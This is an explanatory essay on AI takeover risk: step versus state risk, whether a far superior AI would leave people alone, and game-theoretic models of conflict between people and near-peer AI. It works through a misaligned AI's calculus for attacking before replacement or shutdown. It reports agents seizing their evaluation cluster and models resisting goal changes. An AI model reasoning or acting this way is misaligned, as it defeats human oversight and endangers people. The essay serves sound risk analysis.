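# Is the transition to superintelligence the most dangerous period, and would a far superior AI leave people alone?

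## The two claims and the terms they use

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every kind of thinking that matters. Leading AI companies are working toward it, and people who study it disagree about whether humanity would survive it. Two claims recur in that dispute, often together, although one is about timing and the other about motive.

The claim about timing is that most of the danger lies in the transition, the period from AI roughly as capable as skilled people to AI that no human effort could resist or overrule. This treats the danger as step risk, which comes from making a change, rather than state risk, which accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, used similar language in a January 2026 essay, writing that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in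 Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). A rite of passage ends, but the phrase alone doesn't show that Amodei thinks the danger ends with it.

The claim about motive is that a system vastly smarter than people would have no reason to concern itself with them, much as people mostly ignore ants. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, found versions of this claim among guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They used language models to break the guests' remarks on AI into chains of premises, then grouped the chains that relied on the same mechanism. Three guests reasoned that advanced AIs might at first find human life fascinating, but would lose interest once they understood it and turn to one another. Another argued that beings of astronomically different capability have nothing to fight over. This is a minority view on the show, where 12 guests gave a version of the argument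 that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity.

A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Someone might think the transition is the most dangerous period because trustworthy AI will protect people afterwards, which doesn't depend on AI losing interest in them. Someone else might agree that a superintelligence would take no interest in people, and expect everyone to die for that reason.

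### The argument that joins them

What connects the claims is a contrast between two sorts of system. A near-peer system is an AI capable enough to threaten humanity, but which humans could still stop, damage or replace. A far superior system is so capable that humans can neither threaten it nor usefully help it. The joined argument then runs:

1. A near-peer system would have the power to harm people on a vast scale.
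2. It would also have a motive, because people could still stop it.
3. A far superior system would have the power without the motive, because nothing people did could affect it.
4. So anyone still alive once systems are far superior is safe.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give the reasoning behind step 2 in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that if an AI is determined to thwart people, the only chance to stop it is before it becomes superintelligent. This could create what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions alarm the other. People would fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI would expect people to shut it down. Both might have an incentive to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

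*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the standoff as a game. Δ is the AI's incentive to confront people, roughly what it gains by fighting rather than cooperating. If Δ is below zero, the AI does worse by fighting, people know this, and peace can be stable. If Δ is zero or more, at least one side does better by abandoning cooperation, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium and conflict follows. Even an AI exactly neutral between fighting and cooperating would end up in conflict, because people could not trust it. People in this game can order a shutdown, so the model applies to near-peer systems but not to far superior ones.

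Step 3 removes a motive for attack, but it also removes a protection for the weaker side, because people who cannot threaten a system cannot hold it to a bargain. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that deals between humans tend to work when neither party can be sure of winning a fight, and that there may be no such balance with a sufficiently intelligent and autonomous AI.

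The larger problem is that step 4 does not follow from the steps before it. Those steps cover only harm that an AI has a motive to do, but the conclusion is that people are safe from harm of every kind. The argument also needs the premise that a far superior system would not harm people without a motive, for instance as a side effect of some other project. Many writers on AI risk reject that premise. The central thesis of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is that an AI could cause a catastrophe without consciousness, hostility or any intention to harm. *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants work on superintelligence halted, goes further. It holds that a superintelligence too powerful to regard people as a threat would still be likely to wipe them out while extracting and using resources.

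### What "it would not bother with us" can mean

The phrase can mean that a system has no reason to attack people, no reason to avoid harming them, or no reason to help them. Only the first meaning is reassuring. The second is alarming, but it is easy to confuse with the first because both describe a system that pays people no attention.

MIRI uses the example of crabgrass at a construction site. The contractor has nothing against the crabgrass, which poses no threat, and would not make a special trip to remove it. The excavator still scrapes it away because a house is being built there. The contractor might well move the foundations if there were a reason to avoid harming the plant, such as a heavy fine for disturbing a protected species.

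Unlike crabgrass, which does not need the contractor's help, people might need an AI's help if by then they rely on AI to run power grids or distribute food. Sienicki and Sienicki list dependence on AI in critical infrastructure among their pathways to catastrophe. A system that stopped doing such work could do great damage without attacking anyone.

Indifference, in the strict sense, means giving human survival no weight, for or against. An indifferent system therefore has no inherent reason to spare or help people. Whether it has a reason to attack them depends on its other goals.

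An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves another aim, such as acquiring energy or removing a threat. MIRI gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because captures help it win, not because it hates them. An AI working toward almost any long-term goal is likelier to reach it if the AI stays switched on, keeps the same goal and controls more resources, so it has instrumental reasons to secure all of these. Five of the podcast guests in Koçak and colleagues' catalogue reject this, arguing that drives toward dominance and self-preservation come from natural selection, whereas AI is designed. MIRI answers that the argument doesn't depend on such drives, because being shut down would hinder nearly any goal. Sienicki and Sienicki say that whether such reasons arise depends on the system and its constraints, and that it doesn't follow that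 every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. If such reasons do arise, people are relevant to an AI both because they can interfere with it and because they take up land, energy and matter that it could use. Once the AI is far superior, people can no longer interfere with it, but those resources are as useful to it as before.

### How capable a system has to be

Rendall and colleagues distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of frogs or fieldmice. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

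Both definitions rank a system by its abilities, whereas "near-peer" and "far superior" describe what people could still do to it or for it. A superintelligence could therefore still be a near-peer in the sense that matters for step 2. MIRI notes that people could threaten a superintelligence by building a second one with different goals. The first would remain a near-peer until it could prevent that. A superintelligence could also be a near-peer because it still needed people to keep it running. One guest in Koçak and colleagues' catalogue expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can maintain itself without human infrastructure.

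How long systems stay near-peer depends much on whether there is an intelligence explosion, I. J. Good's name for a feedback loop in which AI gets better at improving AI. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the usual route. A company builds a model that outperforms its own top researchers at AI research and puts it to work on that research. Training a model takes about 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than running it, so the company can run a great many copies at once. The copies produce a better model, which does the next round of research faster. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that going from human-level to vastly superhuman AI research would take under a year. In a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, 53% thought it at least as likely as not that such a loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster within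 five years. Skeptics reply that data centers take time to build. Rendall and colleagues report a further objection from skeptics, that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production. Hastings-Woodhouse answers that better algorithms can improve AI with no extra computing power. The near-peer stage might be over within months if progress is that fast, though slower progress might give states and societies time to adapt.

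AI already contributes to its own development. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that coding agents play a crucial role in AI engineering, and that this arguably marks the early stages of an intelligence explosion. Many experts now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived, but superintelligence does not exist yet.

### Takeover and extinction

An AI is misaligned if it has aims that seriously conflict with what its developers intended. Takeover means misaligned AI gaining effectively all power, whether or not people die. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, excludes cases where some other group of humans controls the AI and cases where AIs acquire power through trade with humans in deals the AIs largely honor.

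Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, and it can happen even if everyone survives. Takeover is one route to it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slower one, in which people delegate more and more authority to AI until they have no realistic way to take it back, without any system seizing power. They define extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. By contrast, Redwood Research counts a person as dead if an AI remakes them, without informed consent, into someone with wildly different preferences, but not if they freely choose to live on as a digital upload.

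Takeover and extinction need separate probabilities, because one can happen without the other. The chance that a takeover kills everyone is a product:

P(extinction through takeover) = P(takeover) × P(extinction, given takeover)

Redwood Research guesses that human extinction is about 25% likely if an AI takeover happens. If, for illustration, the chance of takeover is 40%, the chance of extinction by this route is 10%. Someone who accepted the same 40% but thought extinction 95% likely after a takeover would put the chance of extinction at 38%, almost four times as high.

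An AI takeover could kill an enormous number of people even if the chance of extinction is modest. Redwood Research expects about half of the people now alive to die if misaligned AI takes over. It estimates a 25% chance that everyone dies, and that in the other 75% of cases an average of about 35% of people die. Each possibility contributes roughly a quarter of the population to the expected toll. The author calls the source low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the numbers are best read as one informed person's guesses.

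Extinction also requires more explanation than takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human populations are widely dispersed and live in different circumstances, and that some might adapt even after a severe disaster. Anyone who argues that humans would go extinct has to explain why intervention, adaptation and every other means of survival would fail.

The claim that a far superior system would ignore people is mainly about how likely extinction would be if an AI took over. If the claim is true, extinction would be less likely, but a takeover could still happen, and people who survived only because an AI ignored them would have lost control of their future.

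### Who disagrees with whom

Little of the dispute is about values. Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements were about causes or forecasts, and only 11% were about what is desirable.

MIRI expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, and its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. The podcast guests who expect AI to lose interest in people think it would leave them alone. Redwood Research agrees with MIRI that an all-powerful AI with no motivation to keep people alive would kill them, but thinks AI would more likely than not have at least a little such motivation, and that a little would be enough. *But why would the AI kill us?* disagrees, arguing that making an AI care even a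 tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely. On timing, Rendall and colleagues see a danger of conflict before superintelligence, while people can still act, whereas MIRI places the point of no return at its arrival.

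## The view that the danger is a one-time passage

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) takes his picture of a dangerous passage from the film version of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. An international panel asks an astronomer what one question she would put to an alien civilization, and she says she would ask how it got through its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei recalls the scene because he thinks humanity is about to gain almost unimaginable power and may lack the maturity to use it.

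The adolescence metaphor implies that danger rises when a civilization becomes able to destroy itself before it has learned restraint, and falls if the civilization survives and matures. The general form of this idea is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk (the risk of extinction or some equally permanent disaster) is unusually high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Amodei seems to accept both the rise and the fall. He describes an earlier, more hopeful essay as the dream of a civilization that had "made it through to adulthood" and dealt with the risks, and says the new essay is about the passage itself. However, he says he does not mean to convey certainty or even likelihood.

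The view therefore makes two claims that need separate support. The first is that the period when superintelligence is built is much more dangerous than an ordinary stretch of years. The second is that surviving this period makes later years safer.

### Step risk and state risk

Nick Bostrom seems to have originated the distinction between state risk and step risk in his book *Superintelligence*, according to *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. If nobody tries to deflect them, the total chance that one of a given size hits Earth grows with every year of exposure. A step risk begins only when a particular change begins, and its total size does not generally depend on how long that change takes. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example.

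On this view, the outcome is settled at around the time a superintelligence becomes impossible to overrule. If developers have given it the right aims, and those aims are stable, they do not have to get lucky again every year, but if the aims are wrong, people cannot correct them afterwards.

The step could be so risky because developers can test an alignment method only on systems that people can still correct, but the method has to work on a system that they can't. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work. But according to Tom Reed's summary of a June 2026 podcast interview, Irving sees no compelling evidence that the plans will keep working beyond human-level AI.

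A short formula combines the two kinds of risk. Let *h* be the yearly state risk, *T* the number of years before the step, and *p* the step risk. Then:

P(survival) = exp(−*hT*) × (1 − *p*)

The first factor is the chance of surviving *T* years when every year carries the same small risk, and the second is the chance of getting through the step. If the state risk is 0.1% a year and the step is 20 years away and carries a 10% risk, the first factor is exp(−0.02), or about 98%, and the second is 90%. Humanity's chance of surviving both is then about 88%.

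These numbers are only illustrative, but they show what a peak in risk would look like. Waiting twenty years adds about 2 percentage points of risk, while the step adds nearly 10. It would take about 105 years of state risk at 0.1% a year to match the risk of the step. If the step lasted five years, the risk would average about 2.1% a year, some 20 times the background level.

The formula doesn't require *p* to be large, however. The EA Forum entry gives a general reason why most existential risk probably comes from steps into new situations rather than from states. Human-made risks account for far more of the total than natural risks do, and they are mostly step risks, while natural risks are mostly state risks.

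That argument is weaker than it looks, because some human-made risks, such as nuclear war, do accumulate with time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives figures that imply more than one nuclear close call per decade on average, so the danger has continued long after the bomb was invented. If superintelligence followed the same pattern, the danger would rise during the transition and then stay high. An argument that it would fall after the transition has to rest on something special about AI.

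### Why a successful step could make later years safer

Unlike any earlier invention, an aligned superintelligence could work on all the other risks. Nuclear weapons, for example, did not help people manage the danger they created, except perhaps by frightening them. An aligned superintelligence could find and deflect asteroids and design vaccines faster than a new disease spread. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to enable large medical advances and much better tools for coordination and government, which might also make wars less likely.

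Adding the later years to the formula shows how much depends on this. Let *h′* be the yearly state risk after the step, and let *L* be the whole period of interest:

P(survival) = exp(−*hT*) × (1 − *p*) × exp(−*h′*(*L* − *T*))

With the same figures as before and a period of 1,000 years, the results are:

| What happens | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever takes the step, and state risk stays at 0.1% a year | 37% |
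| The step comes in year 20, and state risk stays at 0.1% | 33% |
| The step comes in year 20, and state risk falls to 0.01% | 80% |
| The step comes in year 20, and state risk falls to 0.001% | 87% |

On these assumptions, the step is a bad gamble over a few decades. If it cuts the yearly risk tenfold, humanity needs about 117 years to make up for the 10% risk of taking it. Over 1,000 years, the step more than doubles the chance of survival. But the entire benefit comes from the fall in state risk, and critics of the time of perils hypothesis doubt that the fall would be so large or last so long.

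MacAskill and Moorhouse also reject the view, which they describe as common among people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment. On this view, AI permanently disempowers humanity if alignment fails, and people use aligned AI to solve every other problem if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some of the other problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and that some of the solutions will work only if people put them in place beforehand. On their account, the passage includes several dangerous steps, and people could fail at one of them even if no AI ever tried to take over.

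### The hazards that people create

MacAskill and Moorhouse start their argument from the growth of research effort. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. In March 2025, they estimated that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and that the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends allow about 25 times as many AI researchers of the same quality each year.

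This growth has little effect on the world's total research effort while AI does only a small part of it, but a large effect once AI contributes as much as people do. Suppose humans and AI each contribute one unit of research effort. A year later, humans contribute about 1.04 units and AI contributes 25, so the total has grown 13-fold. The calculation assumes developers use every improvement to run more copies of the same model. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it probably understates the growth, since developers could also make the models smarter, and in some fields the best human researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues.

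Technology would not advance 13 times faster as a result, because many discoveries depend on experiments that are slow or expensive however many researchers there are, as in high-energy physics or drug development. Even so, MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

To show what that might be like, they imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the decade after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a quite different and much riskier decision.

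The trouble in this story arises because technology speeds up and people do not. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They argue that people would be making many more serious decisions with much less time for each, but they do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall than progress at the ordinary pace.

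**Weapons before defenses.** If AI makes a weapon easier to build before it makes the matching defense easier, people will for a time be able to do damage that nobody can prevent. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology. Amodei is particularly concerned about small groups having biological and cyber weapons.

Such a gap could open if progress speeds up more in some fields than in others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to speed up most in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, including computational biology, and less in fields such as drug development. Dangerous biological knowledge might therefore spread quickly while new medicines still had to go through long trials. Attackers wouldn't necessarily have the advantage everywhere. In computer security, an AI that finds a flaw can also help write the patch, although somebody still has to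 install it.

**Seizure of power by a small group.** This danger is easy to see from Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

In the past, anyone who wanted to rule by force needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and technicians, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. A group that controlled a loyal AI workforce would need far fewer people. Solving alignment would not remove this danger and could make it worse, because an AI that reliably does what its controllers want would also help them seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this human takeover and treat it separately from takeover by misaligned AI.

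Amodei's main worry here is autocratic states. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports that he wants controls on chip exports to China and democracies to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies. MacAskill and Moorhouse would spread data centers and chip production across democratic countries and keep advanced AI available to many parties. They also want power-sharing agreements in place before the intelligence explosion begins. A group that already has decisive power has little reason to sign one.

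In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei argues that governments move too slowly for the pace of AI. He compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses. Amodei grants that governments often have good reasons to be slow, since their powers are grave. He also says good policies were hard to design earlier, when nobody knew exactly what form AI's effects would take.

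Slow decision-making makes the other hazards worse. Societies have usually learned to govern new technologies by making mistakes and correcting them, which works only if they survive the first mistake and have time to correct it before the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent advisers could significantly help governments decide faster, but that the speed of human thought and the schedules of institutions would still slow decisions down.

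If the passage contains several dangerous steps, the formula needs a factor for each:

P(coming through) = exp(−*hT*) × (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃)

Each *p* is the chance of failing at that step after getting through the ones before it. "Coming through" has to mean keeping control of the future as well as staying alive, since a human seizure of power might kill few people. Suppose the risk is 10% for AI takeover, 5% for a permanent seizure of power by a small group, and 3% for an irrecoverable disaster from new weapons. With the same 20 years of state risk as before, the chance of coming through falls from 88% to 81%. Solving alignment completely would raise it only to 90%. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate why MacAskill and Moorhouse think preparation has to cover more than alignment.

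### How near the peak might be

People who hold this view tend to think the passage has already begun or will begin soon. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be much further off. Glenn Lockwood's excerpts from the essay include a similar estimate for when one generation of AI builds the next on its own. Irving thought in June that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.

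Paul Christiano warns that the risk of AI taking over by late 2029 is high, and he considers this his most important point. He made it at the start of the first of three Hinton Lectures, in Toronto on November 9, 2026, and the transcript was published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made modern chatbots possible, and later ran safety at the US government's main AI agency. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

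Christiano has in mind a takeover in which people who tried to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance of this would be roughly 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects them to go more slowly, which makes the risk lower, but still exceptionally high under realistic policies. He sees meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months, though much of it comes later.

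Christiano said that he has no model or set of comparable cases from which to calculate a probability. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), however, in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. These figures imply a risk of about 5.9% a year in the second and third years if no such loss occurs in the first, so by his estimates the danger would still be rising over that period. They don't indicate when it would fall, and they are consistent with the years after 2029 being just as dangerous.

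Christiano's warning is notable partly because he used to be more relaxed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Infobae also reports some skepticism from the technology site Gizmodo, which pointed out that urgency helps some AI safety groups raise money but added that it would be cynical to leave the matter there.

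Christiano thinks the danger is close mostly because of the pace of progress. According to Infobae, he said that the share of ten-hour or so freelance jobs in a test that AI could complete acceptably had risen from under 2% to around 40% in a year. He also said that AI had advanced more in mathematics during October than in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he argued the same could happen in machine learning. That field is messier and depends more on computing power, but companies are putting much more money and attention into automating it.

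He expects progress to slow eventually but sees no evidence that it will within four years. He thinks that by then there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. In an earlier interview, which BetaKit published as *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he gave a much shorter timeline for the point that matters most to this view. He saw a real chance that within six to 18 months humanity would find it very hard to defeat AI systems that chose to fight. If he was right, the transition could be nearly over by the middle of 2028.

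Christiano also points to an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster of computers running their evaluation. He says it followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Because those differences are large, the incident shows that agents can escalate in ways their developers did not intend, but is weaker evidence about whether future agents would want lasting control.

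### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best public evidence about the pace comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its researchers examined internal data at Anthropic to find out whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. They saw training data, computing records and test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff.

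For the main measurement, METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of benchmark scores. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Weighing all the evidence, METR concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

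The unreleased models affect this result. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz thinks that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Rodriguez explains part of the reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it had lasted so long. People still direct the work and mainly use AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully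 autonomous research would soon play a larger part.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team disagreed on some points. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

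The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on researchers' other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison. But automating more research tasks could accelerate progress further. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its understanding of these bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

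Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues that a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from it to estimate how much AI must be speeding up each researcher:

1. Progress in AI comes from more computing power and from better methods. Only the methods have sped up, so they have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
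2. Better methods in turn need both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, output grows with the square root of labor. Labor therefore has to grow by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up might be about tenfold.

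If computing power and better methods used to contribute equally, each supplied one unit of progress out of two. If the total doubles to four while computing power still supplies one, methods must supply three.

Cotra's tenfold figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This match supports Cotra's figure only weakly, because METR regarded these informal polls as very weak evidence, and Cotra's second step weights labor and computing power equally for convenience. If labor mattered more, the speed-up needed would be smaller.

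Cotra reckons that if each improvement in AI keeps speeding up the next, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes another extrapolation, by Benjamin Todd, in which Anthropic's AI leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both depend on the feedback loop continuing to strengthen, but METR could not rule out that it had missed a bottleneck.

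METR measured the speed of progress, not its danger. In the survival formula, faster progress mainly shortens *T*. If the step were two years away instead of 20, with everything else unchanged, the chance of survival would rise from 88% to 90%, because humanity would be exposed to state risk for less time. Acceleration lowers the chance of survival only if it also raises *p*. Rodriguez gives a reason to think it would. Each new model helps build the next one sooner, which leaves less time to check that each one is safe before it starts work.

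## Why systems near human level could be more dangerous than far superior ones

When developers replace models quickly, each model is in use for only a short time. This matters little to an aligned model, but a misaligned one that can plan ahead has a deadline to act, because people may soon retrain it or replace it with a model that has other aims. This deadline makes the security dilemma between people and a near-peer system more dangerous.

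*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) studies only AI with roughly human-level power. As the gap in power widens, the stronger side loses less by fighting, so it has less reason to bargain. We don't need a theory of strategic conflict to explain why a far more powerful AI might harm people, just as we don't need one to explain why people step on ant-hills.

### Acting early or never

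Suppose lasting control of the world is worth 100 to a misaligned AI and shutdown is worth nothing. The AI has a 10% chance of winning if it attacks now and an 80% chance if it attacks in a year. Attacking now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 80, so it waits. But if its developer is 90% likely to replace it within the year, waiting is worth only 8, and the AI does better to attack now, even though it will probably lose.

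This calculation assumes that the replacement would not share the AI's aims. If it did, the AI would lose little by giving way. It also assumes that the AI gets nothing from cooperating. If people reliably let it pursue its aims, and this was worth 30 to it, it would have no reason to attack until its chance of winning passed 30%.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* why a company would want to replace an AI that is only partly misaligned. An AI whose goals overlap 40% with the company's is worth much less to it than one whose goals overlap 80%. Under current law the AI is the company's property, so the company may delete it at will, and governments would probably support the company if the AI resisted. The company benefits from replacing the AI, but the risk of retaliation falls on anyone who might come to the company's aid, possibly all of humanity. A company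 might therefore start a conflict that most people would rather avoid.

Such a fight could escalate quickly. An AI that killed one executive to prevent a shutdown would face reprisals from many more people, and an AI that people disabled only temporarily might come back better prepared. Each side therefore has a reason to make its first attack decisive. The threat of punishment would not deter the AI, because it already expects people to shut it down.

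Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do people, so each side ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if both held back. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

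The argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, but that order is an assumption. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real situation might be a different game, such as one where each side would prefer to cooperate if it expected the other to. They focus on the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. They also cite tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. Those tests show that a motive to resist can arise, but people could switch those models off instantly, so the tests are weak evidence of when an AI would think a real attack worthwhile.

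### Why a side that is gaining power cannot promise restraint

War destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In one of Goldstein's examples, a side has a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources at stake, so it can expect 40% of the total from fighting (0.5 × 0.8). If the other side has the same prospects, both do better under any split that gives each more than 40%.

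Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that rational states sometimes fight partly because of the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war but can't trust each other to keep it. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Each would like even better to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can believe the other's promise not to. The prospect of repeated dealings doesn't help, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

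Shifting power creates a similar problem even when neither side would gain from a surprise attack. A side that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is strong. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism operates in wars driven by the advantage of surprise and in wars to stop a rival's rise.

To see how this can make one side attack, suppose that people and an AI have resources worth 100 to divide in each of two periods. The AI's chance of winning a war is 20% in the first period and 90% in the second. War destroys a fifth of the resources still to be divided, and the winner keeps the rest.

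1. If people attack now, 160 of the 200 survives. People can expect 80% of that, or 128, and the AI can expect 32.
2. Peace preserves all 200. A split of 140 for people and 60 for the AI would be better than war for both.
3. In the second period, the AI has no reason to honor that split. People could by then expect only 8 from a war (10% of the 80 that would survive), so they would accept an offer of just over 8.
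4. The most the AI can do in the first period is let people have all 100. That gives them about 108 in total, which is less than the 128 they can expect from attacking.

People therefore attack, although both sides know that the 140–60 split would be better for both. The AI also loses because it can't make a binding promise, ending up with an expected 32 when it would have settled for 60.

The result depends on how far power shifts and how destructive war is. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 60%, people could expect at least 132 from peace and would not attack. They also would not attack if war destroyed half the resources, because attacking would then be worth only 80 to them.

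In the second period of the example, the AI offers people very little and they have to take it, but it never plans to massacre them. Fearon argues that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. People might thus have reason to strike at an AI to avoid disempowerment, even if they were certain that it would never kill anyone.

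Fearon also gives a condition for the case where the bargaining never ends. The declining side attacks if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Here *p*₁ is the rising side's chance of winning now, *p*₂ is its chance from the next period on, and *c* is the declining side's cost of war, as a multiple of one period's resources. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a side values the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, *c* is 1 and the AI's chance of winning now is 20%, people attack if they expect that chance to exceed about 23% from the next period on. A much smaller rise triggers an attack here than in the two-period example, because the AI has only one period in which to compensate people for a loss that lasts forever.

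Historians have found this motive in many wars. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. German leaders accepted a high risk of war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia would become too strong. But Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The commitment problem between people and AI may also mostly make other causes of conflict more dangerous.

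### Bargains between people and AI

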